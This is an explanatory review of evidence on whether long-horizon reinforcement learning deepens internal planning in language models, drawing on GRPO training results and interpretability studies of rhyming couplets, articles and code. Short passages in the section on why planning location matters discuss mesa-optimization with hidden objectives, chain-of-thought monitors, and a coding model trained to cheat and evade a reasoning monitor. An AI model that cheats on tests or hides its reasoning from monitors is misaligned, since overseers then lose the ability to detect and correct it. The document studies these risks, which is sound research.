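# Has long-horizon reinforcement learning deepened internal planning in language models? The evidence from 2024 to 2026

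## What the question asks and what would answer it

Long-horizon reinforcement learning trains a language model on tasks that take many steps, such as repairing a program or answering a question that needs dozens of web searches, and gives a reward only at the end. AI developers have used it increasingly since 2024, and their models now finish much longer jobs than they did then. A model that completes a long job has presumably planned it, but it could keep the plan in several places. It may hold the plan inside the network, in numbers that people can't interpret directly, write it out before acting, or save it in a file and return to it later.

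A model plans internally when its network represents a later output or action before the model writes it, and that representation shapes the steps leading to it. The question is whether training on long tasks has made models plan further ahead in this way, or whether their improvement has another cause. Benchmark scores alone cannot answer this, because a model can score higher either by planning better or by making fewer mistakes.

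### Where a language model could keep a plan

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. One run of the network, called a forward pass, takes in all the text so far and produces one token; the software appends that token and runs the network again. Nearly all current models are Transformers, which are stacks of layers. Each layer computes a vector of numbers, called the hidden state, at each token position. Hidden states persist, so when the model writes its five-hundredth token, the upper layers can still use what the lower layers computed at the tenth.

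As a model computes each token, information moves only from lower layers to higher ones. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) points out that information can get from a later layer back to an earlier one only through a written token. Any sufficiently long chain of steps, each depending on the one before, therefore has to pass through text. Visible reasoning (the text a model writes before its answer or action, also called chain of thought or thinking) thus serves as a working memory.

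This limits how much step-by-step search a network can do internally, but it does not limit, at least not in the same way, how far ahead a represented outcome can lie. A model might recognise from a bug report, in a single forward pass, that the fix belongs in the date parser, and that representation might then steer the next forty commands. The documented cases are much smaller. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) gave the open model Qwen-3 14B the words "Someone who handles financial records is". The model continued with "an", and they traced the choice partly to internal features representing "accountant", a word it had not yet written.

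### Training on outcomes

The evidence concerns four kinds of model. A base model has learned only to predict text. An instruction-tuned model has also been trained to follow requests, but not to reason at length. A reasoning-trained model has been trained to reason at length before it answers, usually through reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. An agentically trained model has been trained by reinforcement learning on tasks with many tool calls or environment steps, where it runs a command, reads the result and acts again.

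*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the step from a base model to a reasoning-trained model. DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning directly to DeepSeek-V3-Base to produce DeepSeek-R1-Zero. It used an outcome reward, which depends only on the final result, and a small formatting requirement that the reasoning appear between the right tags, but it did not grade the reasoning itself. During training, accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and responses grew steadily longer.

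The algorithm was group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which DeepSeek had introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). An older method, PPO, trains a second network to estimate how well an attempt is going. GRPO does without it. The model makes a group of attempts at the same task (16 for R1-Zero), and the algorithm compares each with the rest:

advantage of an attempt = (its reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

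Training then makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. Suppose an agent tries eight times to fix a bug and passes the tests twice. With a reward of 1 for passing and 0 otherwise, the mean is 0.25, each success has an advantage of about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. Every token in a successful attempt is reinforced equally, whether it is part of the key insight or of an unnecessary directory listing. If all eight attempts fail, every advantage is zero and the task contributes nothing. The formula has no term for planning, so training reinforces whatever made success more likely, whether it is in hidden states, in the reasoning text or in a file.

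The training horizon is the number of steps between the start of a training task and its reward. It is easy to confuse with the planning horizon, which is how far ahead of the current token or action a model's internal plan reaches. An agent could complete a 200-step coding task with a planning horizon of one step if it checked the state of the repository each time and did the obvious next thing. A model's time horizon is the length of job it can complete, measured in human working time. This is a measure of results and doesn't show how long either of the other two horizons is.

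Longer runs are poor evidence that an agent plans further ahead, because lengthening the training horizon can also change habits that have little to do with foresight, such as when the agent stops. *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) reports that agents trained on short horizons give up too early, while agents trained on very long ones keep acting when they no longer need to.

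### Why it matters where the planning happens

The worry behind the question goes back to *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019), which argued that training on hard tasks may produce a network that itself searches through possible plans and picks those that score well on an internal objective. Nobody specified that objective, and it may differ from the reward. If the network writes out its search, people can inspect it. Korbak and colleagues recommend automated monitors that read the visible reasoning and flag a suspicious action before it takes effect, but such a monitor can't detect a search that stays in hidden states. Even written reasoning is imperfect evidence. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) treats it as another learned representation, shaped by whatever helps to earn the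 reward. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues trained a small coding model to get past a monitor, and a monitor that read only the model's reasoning then caught 1.4% of its cheating solutions.

The 2019 argument rests on an economy of effort. Imagine that training has a total budget P of optimization to spend on a world of N different situations, each of which needs its own way of acting. It can spend part of the budget, f(x), on building a network capable of x units of search when it meets a situation. The remainder it spreads over all N situations as ready-made habits. Each situation then benefits from

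(P − f(x)) / N + x

As N grows, the share from habits shrinks and x dominates, so training increasingly favours networks that do their own search. Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model. They add that pressure towards compact solutions also favours search, because a general maze-solver is shorter to encode than every turn of one long maze. The ability to store intermediate results favours it too, while a penalty on running time works against it. They concede that the conditions for learned search are "very poorly understood".

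Hubinger and colleagues argue that training on more varied tasks favours models that learn to search, and fixing bugs across thousands of unlike repositories looks like that kind of training. Their argument leaves open where the search would happen. A forward pass has a fixed number of layers, which severely limits how many sequential steps it can compute, while visible reasoning provides storage, which favours search. Even if they are right that training produces search, most of it could happen in the visible reasoning.

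Reinforcement learning has produced internal plans in at least one network. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. They used simple predictors on its hidden states to predict which way it would later push a box off a given square, and they could steer it onto a different plan by altering those states. This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can produce internal planning, but weak evidence about language models, because the Sokoban network ran several rounds of internal computation per move, trained on 250 million moves of a single puzzle, and could not write out its plans as text.

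In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Evan Hubinger still rated long-horizon reinforcement learning the most concerning route to misaligned models, but thought the field had not really encountered it yet. He thought relatively small amounts of reinforcement learning mostly draw out a character that the base model already contains.

### One agent, five explanations

In an agentic software task, as *daVinci-Dev* (2026) defines it, an agent receives a repository and a description of a problem, then takes a series of actions, seeing the result of each before taking the next. The attempt is then scored as a success or a failure, typically by running a test suite. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *MCP-Universe RL*, trained an agent on tasks of this kind built from real bug reports. They started from gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model already trained to reason, and gave it a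 single shell tool. They trained it using GRPO, with eight attempts per task and a hidden test suite to determine the reward. Over 60 training steps, the success rate rose from about 0.11 to about 0.43, and the average response grew from 13,000 to 33,000 tokens.

One possibility is that training deepened the agent's internal planning. In that case, after reading the report and a few files, the agent would represent the edit it will make much later, and that representation would determine which files it opens in the meantime.

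The gain may instead come from better visible reasoning, with the agent working out the repair in writing at greater length and with more checking. R1-Zero shows that outcome rewards can produce this. The longer responses are consistent with this explanation, although Luo and colleagues attribute them to more investigative turns before the first edit, which is not quite the same as more thought per turn.

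A more modest reading is selection, in which training adds no new ability and only makes the model use the base model's abilities more reliably. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (Wang, Dravid and colleagues, 2026) supports this reading. In its experiment, the base model Olmo-3-7B was forced to begin its answers with a full stop, a blank line and the word "Okay". That alone raised its accuracy on a set of mathematics problems from 42% to 78%, against 75% for the version with reinforcement learning. Given the same text, the two versions differed most in their predictions for the first two tokens and largely agreed after that. This shows that a small change to the start of an answer can produce a large gain in score, but the result may not carry over to agents, because a task such as fixing a bug can go wrong at many later steps.

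More reliable execution of each step would also be enough to raise success rates on long tasks. Suppose a repair takes forty steps, all of which must succeed, and that failures are independent. Raising the success rate of each step from 94.6% to 97.9% then raises the success rate of the whole repair from 11% to 43%, with no change in planning.

Lastly, the plan may be stored in files. An agent with shell access can write a to-do list, and if it rereads the list after every edit, it needs to keep very little of the plan in its hidden states.

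Several of these explanations can hold at once, and they may reinforce one another, since long plans only help an agent that can carry out the steps. The training curve that Luo and colleagues published is compatible with all five, so telling them apart requires tests for which they predict different results. The table lists the result to expect from each kind of test if a given explanation accounts for most of the gain.

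| Test | Deeper internal planning | Better visible reasoning | Selection of base abilities | Steadier execution | Plans in files |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe: a small predictor tries to read later edits from hidden states | Reads edits further ahead than before training | Reads further ahead only once the reasoning text has named the edit | Reads equally far in a base model with the right opening | No change in reach | Reads further ahead only after the agent has written or opened the file |
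| Causal intervention: researchers alter a hidden state mid-run | Altering the represented edit redirects many earlier steps | Altering the written reasoning redirects the steps | The same intervention works in the base model | Effects stop at the next step or so | Altering the file redirects the steps |
| Model diffing: comparing internals before and after training | New or stronger features for distant actions | Changes in how the model starts, checks and revises its reasoning | Small changes, mostly in which approach the model starts | Changes around tool calls and error handling | Changes around writing and reading notes |
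| Thinking-off test | Much of the gain survives | Most of the gain disappears | The gain shrinks to what the base model can do without text | Gains on single steps survive | The gain survives while files remain available |
| Planning puzzles | Longer solutions, even without written work | Longer solutions only with written work | Nothing the base model cannot solve in many attempts | Fewer illegal moves, same look-ahead | Gains only where the model may keep notes |
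| Longer training horizon, all else fixed | Planning horizon grows | Reasoning text grows or improves | Same ceiling, which the model reaches more often | Fewer errors per step at every task length | More notes, or better ones |
| Agent tasks under altered conditions | The gain survives the loss of notes and reasoning text | The gain depends on the reasoning text | Many base-model attempts include a success | The gain remains when researchers supply the plan | The gain goes when researchers remove the files |

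No single row settles the question. For instance, a gain that persists with thinking switched off is about as consistent with steadier execution as with deeper internal planning. A probe that predicts later output doesn't establish planning either. Hanna and Ameisen give the example of a model that always outputs the same token, where a probe could predict the output far in advance even though the model has no plan.

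### What gets in the way of a fair comparison

In practice researchers mostly compare models that somebody has already released, and these differ in much besides the training horizon.

Size is the most obvious difference, besides training, between an older model and a newer, agentically trained one. If the newer model is larger, its size might explain any extra internal planning. Hanna and Ameisen tested models from one family, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, on choosing between "a" and "an". The smallest always wrote "a", the mid-sized ones did gradually better as size increased, and only the 14-billion-parameter model reliably used "an" correctly.

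The base model may also have learned from reasoning traces before reinforcement learning begins. DeepSeek's researchers trained V3-Base on ordinary web pages and e-books, without deliberately adding synthetic text. But they acknowledge in the supplement to the journal version, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), that the data included a significant volume of reasoning traces, and that some pages held many answers generated by OpenAI models. Wang and colleagues showed that such exposure affects a model's behaviour. In the data for Olmo's mid-training (a stage between pretraining and reinforcement learning), "Okay" opens 83% of the synthetic reasoning traces. When they replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout a sample of that data and retrained the model, an opening of "Chicken" yielded a score of 37.2% on the mathematics problems, up from 2.4%.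 Behaviour that reinforcement learning seems to create may therefore have been learned from earlier training data. The same could be true of tool use, since *daVinci-Dev* concerns mid-training on agent-style material.

Distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another, also makes the effects of reinforcement learning harder to isolate. DeepSeek made several small models this way from R1. They reason at length without having gone through R1's reinforcement learning, so their internal workings reflect imitation at least in part. DeepSeek trained R1 by alternating reinforcement learning with supervised training on examples. R1-Zero skipped the supervised stages, which makes it the better model to compare with the base model.

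An agent's performance also depends on its harness, the software that supplies the model with tools, files, memory and prompts. The survey *The Horizon Gap* (2026) concludes that control over long tasks increasingly depends more on the harness than on the model's own reliability, and that the two are hard to separate. A new model in a new harness may run longer because the harness retries automatically.

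### The ideal comparison

To answer the question, researchers could train copies of one pretrained model by reinforcement learning in the same environment, with rewards that arrive after, say, 4, 16 or 64 steps, keeping the size, data, algorithm and harness the same. They would then measure the planning horizon inside each copy on tasks that none of the copies had seen. An additional copy could do the 64-step tasks but receive a reward every few steps, to separate the effect of the work's length from that of the reward's delay. If the planning horizon grew with the training horizon, that would be much better evidence than a comparison of any two released models.

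It is hard to vary the length of a task while keeping everything else the same. *State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer* (2026) trained models on worked examples of 4, 8 and 16 steps. The number of example actions was fixed at 800, so the models saw 200, 100 and 50 complete tasks respectively. Longer tasks also produced more and larger intermediate files, and the experiment could not separate the effect of those files from the effect of the number of steps.

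GRPO adds another imbalance, because a task gives it little training signal when every attempt fails. If every task had the 0.11 chance of success with which Luo's agent began, all eight attempts would fail on about 39% of tasks. With a 0.01 chance, they would fail on about 92%. Models trained at long horizons may therefore have less to learn from.

Men, Jin and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Physics of Multi-Turn Long-Horizon Planning* that opaque pretraining data make it impossible to tell whether planning ability existed before post-training or arose during it. Instead of using internet data, they train models in an artificial world of recipes and ingredients, where they control the task length and the quality of the examples. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) takes a similar approach with synthetic reasoning problems. In that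 study, mid-training followed by reinforcement learning beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8% on the hardest unfamiliar problems, which suggests that a before-and-after comparison can mislead badly if it omits mid-training. These controlled settings are less realistic, so it takes a further inference to apply their results to an agent working in a real code repository.

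## Finding plans in a model's activations

To judge what long-horizon training adds, we need to know how much language models plan internally without it. Researchers have measured this by examining a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it runs, while it writes something short, such as a line of verse.

In *Future Lens*, Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) tested how much of the upcoming text a single hidden state contains. They gave GPT-J-6B, a base model, openings such as "Madison Square Garden is located in", then copied the hidden state at "in" into an unrelated prompt and checked whether the model wrote "New York City". With a prompt trained to draw out this information, they could predict later tokens correctly more than 48% of the time, compared with 20% for a baseline that used only which tokens tend to follow which. They tested only positions where GPT-J had predicted the next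 token correctly, which probably inflates the accuracy. The result is also weak evidence about planning, because the name comes right after "in", leaving no intermediate steps for the hidden state to shape.

Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?*, tested two explanations for why activations contain information about later tokens. In the first, which they called pre-caching, the network computes something because it will help predict a later token, even if this makes its prediction of the current token worse. In the second, breadcrumbs, the work done for the current token happens to be useful later too. According to the summary *Distillation of Do language models plan for future tokens*, they blocked the part of the training signal that rewards help for later tokens, and compared the results with ordinary training. The blocked models did worse at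 multiplication, but on ordinary text a GPT-2 model performed about equally well either way. Breadcrumbs therefore seem to explain most of what small models carry forward in natural language, though Wu, Morris and Levine found that pre-caching becomes more important as models grow.

### The rhyming couplet

A rhyming couplet is a good test of planning because its last word has to rhyme with the end of the first line and make sense after the words before it. A model could improvise, looking for a rhyme only when it reaches the end of the second line, or it could choose the last word before writing that line. According to *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), Anthropic's researchers expected the model to improvise and set out to show that it did not plan ahead.

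In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024, the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". To find out where "rabbit" came from, they used a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, trained to reproduce much of the model's internal computation using 30 million features. Each feature is inactive on most text, and many respond to one recognisable thing, such as a word or a sound. They could then trace which features had made "rabbit" more likely.

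Lindsey and colleagues traced the word "rabbit" back to the newline token between the two lines. At that token, before the model had written any of the second line, features for the rhyme sound of "grab it" activated features for two candidate endings, "rabbit" and "habit". Those features then promoted the word "rabbit" at the end of the line. But a transcoder copies the model imperfectly, so the plan was only a hypothesis until they tested it on the original model.

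Researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features at the newline by setting them to a negative multiple of their normal value, and the model wrote a line ending in "habit" instead. They also suppressed both the "rabbit" and "habit" features and added a feature for "green", which they had found in a different poem. The model then wrote a line ending in "green" that made sense but didn't rhyme. The same intervention at other tokens had no effect on the ending, which suggests that the model chooses the ending at the newline.

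The intervention also changed the words before the rhyme. In the original line, the "rabbit" features promoted features for comparisons, which helped produce the word "like". With "rabbit" suppressed, the model wrote a transition that suited "habit". Lindsey and colleagues then injected either "rabbit" or "green" in a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. For example, after the line "Boxes of books, a reader's delight", injecting "green" produced "Shelves lined with stories, vibrant and green", while injecting "rabbit" produced a line about stories making "pages hop and bounce like a rabbit".

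Suppression is more telling than injection because it removes something the model had put there itself. Injection shows that the model can write towards a word someone else chose, but the model might rarely use this ability. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated. They do not know whether the model planned in the other half, since their transcoder may have lacked the right features. They present their cases as proof that such mechanisms exist, and say their selection is biased towards what their tools can detect.

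### Information a model holds without using it

Before this work, most of the evidence for internal planning came from probes, which can pick up information that the model never uses.

Hanna and Ameisen showed the problem by repeating an experiment by Dong and colleagues, who had taken successful probing as a sign of planning. They gave models the first sentence of a children's story and asked for another sentence introducing a new animal. A probe on the hidden state at the prompt's last token could predict fairly well which of four common animals the model would name, with an F1 score (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) between 0.6 and 0.7 for Llama-3 8B. Hanna and Ameisen then copied that token's hidden states in every layer from a prompt that had led to one animal into a prompt that had led to another. If those states contained the plan, the model should have switched to the first animal.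 This happened in fewer than 10% of cases for every model tested, and mostly the animal didn't change at all.

They acknowledge that the plan could be spread over several positions, in which case changing one wouldn't be enough. The stories are another reason for doubt. One model wrote that "a small, curious fox darted into the garage", but almost any animal can be small and curious, so the model could have written those words before choosing the fox.

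In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) applied both kinds of test to couplets, using fourteen open models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families. They first trained linear probes to predict the rhyming word that the model would later write. In ordinary text, probes predicting eight tokens ahead did no better than a baseline that used only token frequencies. In couplets, the rhyming word came eight tokens after the newline on average, but probes at the newline predicted it far better than probes did at that distance in ordinary text. In the largest model of each family, they also did clearly better than probes at the first token of the new line, so the information is concentrated at the line break.

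Ma and Rui then tested whether the models use it. They took pairs of first lines that differed only in their last word, such as "She felt a sudden sense of fright" and "She felt a sudden sense of fear". While a model was completing the "fright" line, they used activation patching to replace its hidden states at one token with those from the "fear" line, and counted how often the second line then rhymed with "fear". One that did was "and hoped that someone would appear". Hidden states from an unrelated sentence had almost no such effect, so disruption alone did not cause the change.

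The table gives the share of second lines that switched to the other rhyme when Ma and Rui replaced the hidden states of all layers at a single token.

| Model | Changed at the last word of the first line | Changed at the newline |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

Only Gemma-3-27B relied on the newline. When Ma and Rui changed one layer at a time, the effect at the last word fell sharply around layer 30, while the effect at the newline rose, peaking at 63%. They traced the transfer to five attention heads, the components that move information between token positions. Replacing the output of those five heads switched about 57% of the lines to the other rhyme. In the other thirteen models, including those where the probes worked well, changing the newline had almost no effect.

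A model that doesn't plan could also produce the high figures for the last word. Replacing the hidden states of "fright" with those of "fear" is nearly the same as changing the word itself, so a model that used the first line's last word to choose a rhyme only at the end of the second line would react in the same way. The experiment is also small, with five pairs of first lines and a 95% confidence interval of 48% to 78% around the 63%. Ma and Rui cannot say what in the design or training of Gemma-3-27B makes it different.

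### Writing towards a word

A model may represent a rhyme word in advance without writing the line to fit it. Hanna and Ameisen therefore say a model is planning only if it meets two conditions. In forward planning, an internal representation of a word or concept causes the model to produce it later. In backward planning, the same representation causes the model to write a context that fits it. Their example is the sentence "The capital of Texas is Austin". A model may represent "Austin" as early as "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" later. Such a model has planned forward but not backward, because it would have written "is" whatever the capital was.

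Their test with "an accountant" isolates the backward part, because the article has to fit a noun the model has not yet written. When Hanna and Ameisen silenced the features for the planned noun, "an" became less likely. When they amplified the same features fivefold in cases a model had got wrong, "an" became much more likely, even in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models that often failed without this intervention. Amplifying random features did not help. Neither silencing nor amplifying the noun's features made much difference where the right article was "a", the more common article and the models' default.

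Hanna and Ameisen's second task makes it less plausible that the model simply treats "an accountant" as a single long word, which would require no planning. They told the models that there had been, say, two cats and that one had gone away, then had them complete a sentence beginning "Now, there". Small models wrote things like "there are 1 dog". They gave the correct number after the wrong verb, so they could work it out, but it did not influence their choice of verb. The 14-billion-parameter model got the verb right.

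These plans reach a word or two ahead. Hanna and Ameisen found much less planning in couplets, where a plan would have to span a line, and Qwen3 models showed little sign of a plan when they began the second line. Towards the end of that line, features that respond to an approaching line ending became active and directed the model's attention to the end of the first line, from which it retrieved the rhyme sound. When the researchers amplified those features near the start of the second line, the larger models rhymed more than two tokens too early. Looking back in this way would explain why Ma and Rui could redirect Qwen3 at the rhyme word but not at the newline.

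Hanna and Ameisen then replaced the rhyme features at the end of the first line with those of a different rhyme. The 14-billion-parameter model adopted the new rhyme about 40% of the time, a fairly high rate given that it normally rhymed correctly only about 60% of the time. This showed forward planning. To test for backward planning, they removed the last word from lines written with and without the intervention, then had the model finish both while they kept steering it towards the new rhyme. It was equally likely to produce that rhyme for both sets of lines, so although the intervention had changed the words leading up to the rhyme, those changes had not made the new rhyme more likely.

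A few circuits in the largest model were exceptions. They contained a feature for a specific word, such as "night", that was active shortly before the word itself. When such features were amplified in plain prose, the model sometimes produced whole phrases, such as "in the night" or "had a recurring dream". But at best about 10% of the altered texts contained the intended word, adapted to fit it and stayed coherent.

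### Why estimates of planning differ

In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) tested 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters and reached a much more generous conclusion, describing implicit planning (their term for internal planning) as a "universal mechanism". Eleven of the 23 were base models, whose planning cannot have come from later reinforcement learning.

Their method needs no transcoder. To turn lines that rhyme with "wing" into lines that rhyme with "light", they averaged a model's hidden states over 85 first lines of each sort and took the difference:

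steering vector = 1.5 × (average for "-ight" lines − average for "-ing" lines)

They added this vector to the hidden state at one token and let the model continue writing. In nearly all the models, the target rhyme then appeared about as often as correct rhymes did without steering. To test for backward planning, they removed the first line and the last word of the second, then asked the model to complete the second line. If the line had prepared for its rhyme, a word from the right rhyme family should still appear more often than chance. This happened in all 23 models, and lines written under steering led to the new rhyme about as reliably as normal lines led to theirs.

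The measurements in this study and the other two conflict much less than the conclusions do. Maar and colleagues could steer every model at the last word of the first line, but steering at the newline had a pronounced effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B. Ma and Rui also found an effect at the newline in Gemma3 27B, and they did not test Gemma2. Maar and colleagues count an effect at the last word as evidence of forward planning, whereas Ma and Rui take it as a sign that the model keeps attending back to the rhyme word. Ma and Rui's interpretation is safer on the evidence from the last word alone.

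The regeneration test is harder to explain away because it concerns the words leading up to the rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen got a negative result, but their test was more demanding. They kept the first line in view, so the model could get the rhyme from there whatever the second line said, and the lead-up had to add information beyond that. Maar and colleagues removed the first line, so even a faint hint in the remaining words could raise the score. A line that ends "in the" followed by a missing word might pass their test just because of those two words. Their analysis of Gemma2 9B suggests this may happen. Two attention heads carried much of the rhyme information into the second line, and they usually affected the choice of word only towards the end of that line.

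Both groups also tested the choice between "a" and "an", again using different criteria. Hanna and Ameisen recorded whether the model wrote the right article, and their smallest models never wrote "an". Maar and colleagues steered models between pairs of answers such as "whale" and "elephant" and recorded whether the balance of "a" and "an" shifted. It shifted in all 23 models. A small model can shift its probabilities somewhat without ever getting the article right. The prompts may also have contributed to the difference in results. Maar and colleagues showed each model one example with "a" and one with "an", while Hanna and Ameisen showed one example drawn at random from a set in which 77% of the nouns take "a".

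The success of steering also depends on how specific the plan has to be. Maar and colleagues mostly steered towards a rhyme sound, which many words can satisfy. When they tried to make the model end a line on "night" rather than "light", or the reverse, they shifted the probability by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma2 9B and 50 in Gemma3 27B. Lindsey and colleagues could usually get Claude 3.5 Haiku to plan for one particular word. Claude may well plan more specifically than the open models, but the two teams used different interventions, and outsiders cannot repeat the Claude experiment because the model is proprietary.

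The couplet studies support modest internal planning in models of all sizes. In most open models, this planning consists of a rhyme sound that the model can retrieve when needed, plus some preparation in the last few words. Planning a particular word from the line break and building the line around it is well documented only in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where the plan covers only one line of verse.

### Tasks that demand a longer plan

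Models might plan so little because ordinary text seldom requires more. Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025) examined this in *Internal Planning in Language Models* by training small models from scratch on two tasks that need different amounts of foresight. One was an artificial grammar, where the next token depends mostly on nearby tokens. In the other, the model received a graph's connections in random order and had to write out a path from a start node to a goal.

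They wanted to avoid probes, which can learn patterns of their own, and relied on mutual information instead. They compressed all the hidden states computed before the answer into one of a limited number of codes, A. They did the same for the final hidden state behind each token of the answer, giving a code B. Then they counted how often each pair of codes occurred together:

I(A; B) = Σ p(a, b) log [ p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b)) ]

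The sum runs over all pairs of codes. It is zero if the two are independent, and grows as one becomes more informative about the other. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues compare its values only within an experiment, because its absolute size depends on how many codes they allow.

In the grammar task, the shared information fell to about a fifth of its initial value by the tenth token of the answer, but in the path task it stayed high. On paths of four nodes, the hidden states before the answer contained more information about the second intermediate node than about the first. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues suggest that the model works backwards from the goal.

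A simpler explanation is that the early hidden states hold only a compressed record of the prompt. The prompt lists every connection in the graph, and the answer follows from those connections, so such a record would share information with later steps even if the model had not yet worked out any path. A further experiment partly addresses this by using graphs that each contained two correct paths and a decoy, with no shared nodes between them. In models trained in the usual way, the early hidden states held 7.6 times as much information about the correct path that the model did not choose as about the decoy. A mere record of the prompt should not hold more information about one than the other. With six-node paths the ratio dropped to 1.45, and the models solved only 60% of the problems.

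The measure is correlational, because nobody changed a hidden state to see whether the path would change. Still, the results make it plausible that the planning horizon adapts to the training task even without reinforcement learning, since these models had learned only to predict the next token. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues also trained versions to predict several tokens at once, which might be expected to encourage planning further ahead, and found no consistent difference. If the task matters more than the training objective, long agent tasks could lengthen the planning horizon, but so could pretraining on text recording long tasks done by others.

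### Plans that these tests would miss

All the tests on language models described so far start from a known target, usually one word or one sound. This works for rhymes, but many plans don't correspond to any single later token. An agent might intend to reproduce a bug before editing the code, or to leave the riskiest change until last, and it could carry out either plan with thousands of different commands. A probe for a particular word would not detect such a plan, and a researcher wouldn't know which word to suppress.

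Hanna and Ameisen discuss this case in connection with hidden goals, which may shape a model's behaviour without producing a single token that reveals them. They suggest tracing the causes of a more general action, such as a refusal or a suggestion. Researchers would first have to identify a direction in the model's activations that corresponds to the action, and little work of this kind exists. Code is a partial exception, because Nainani and colleagues have searched for planning circuits in Gemma-2-2B.

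Plans can also be hard to detect because they are stored in several places. Maar and colleagues steered a model toward a new answer at a single token of a question that strongly suggested a different one. The model gave the new answer much less often than it did for questions that called for that answer. They suspect that the model spreads its planned answer over many positions and layers. They found similar evidence in Gemma3 27B's rhymes by blocking attention to the newline, the last word, or both. The model still planned well when they blocked either one alone and did badly only when they blocked both. An intervention at one place may therefore fail even though the model has a plan.

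The methods that give the most detail are hard to apply to long texts. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying results for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Anthropic estimated in 2025 that it took a few hours of human effort to understand the circuits behind a prompt of tens of words, while an agent's transcript can be tens of thousands of tokens long. A failure to find long internal plans is therefore weak evidence that they don't exist, because nobody has yet had the means to look for them thoroughly.

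### The effect of size

There is a reason to expect reinforcement learning to encourage planning. During pretraining, a model predicts each token of a text that someone else wrote. Even if it would have chosen "a" before "accountant", the text supplies "an", and the next prediction follows the correct word. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that this weakens the pressure to plan. In on-policy reinforcement learning, the model learns from text it generated itself. It has to continue from its own earlier choices, so it may learn to prepare for later ones.

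This fits the order in which planning seems to develop. Hanna and Ameisen found that forward planning improves before backward planning as models grow. In pretraining, the error on a later token adjusts the hidden states at earlier positions, so a model can learn to store what it will need. But it gets no corresponding signal about which words it should have written earlier, so it can learn backward planning only by imitating writers who planned. None of these studies tested whether reinforcement learning changes this pattern, and Hanna and Ameisen present their suggestion as a hypothesis.

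The studies generally found more signs of planning in larger models. Wu, Morris and Levine found that pre-caching became more important with scale, and Maar and colleagues' planning scores generally rose with model size. In Ma and Rui's experiments, rhyme information was clearly concentrated at the newline in the largest Qwen3 and Llama-3 models, but not in the smaller ones. Hanna and Ameisen think that planning is hard to learn, and that models acquire it only after exhausting simpler ways to improve their predictions. A larger model has the capacity to reach that point on more tasks.

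Gemma2 9B uses the newline, but Llama-3.1-70B, with nearly eight times as many parameters, does not. Differences between families in design or training data must therefore matter as well as size, which makes it risky to compare one developer's reinforcement-trained model with another developer's base model. Within a family, the effect of size can be large enough to be mistaken for an effect of training. In Gemma-3, the advantage of probes at the newline over probes at the next token rose from 11 percentage points at 1 billion parameters to 38 at 27 billion.

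## Comparing base models with instruction-tuned ones

Planning varies with a model's size and family, so the fairest way to see what training adds is to compare the same model before and after it. Many open models come in a base and an instruction-tuned version with the same architecture and number of parameters. Instruction tuning is much lighter than long-horizon reinforcement learning, but these pairs at least show whether some planning exists before either kind of training.

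Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with 2 billion parameters, mainly on short Python programs. Code is useful for studying planning because early symbols often commit the writer to later ones. For example, a comma inside a function call makes sense only if another argument follows.

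### Two conditions for a plan

Nainani and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, networks that break a model's activations into features, much as the transcoders in the couplet studies do. An active feature adds a vector *d* to the hidden state. The team counted a feature as part of a plan for a later token only if it met two conditions.

The first is future-token encoding, which means that the feature promotes a token the model will write later. To find out which tokens a feature promotes, they compared its vector with the vector *u* that the model uses to score each token *w* for output:

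score(w) = d · u(w)

The feature meets the condition if the later token ranks near the top of this list, for example in the top ten.

The second condition, precursor influence, is causal. The researchers subtracted a multiple of *d* from the hidden state at an earlier position and let the model continue. To meet the condition, the intervention had to change the next token and at least one token between it and the target, and remove the target from the output. They called it improvisation if a feature promoted the target but affected the text only at the step just before it. They did not classify cases where the target already appeared in the prompt, since the model might be copying it, or where the intervention produced nonsense.

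This test only requires the earlier words to change, so it is weaker than Hanna and Ameisen's test for backward planning, which requires those words to prepare for the target. If an intervention makes a model write a different program, most of the tokens will change whether or not the original ones prepared for a later target.

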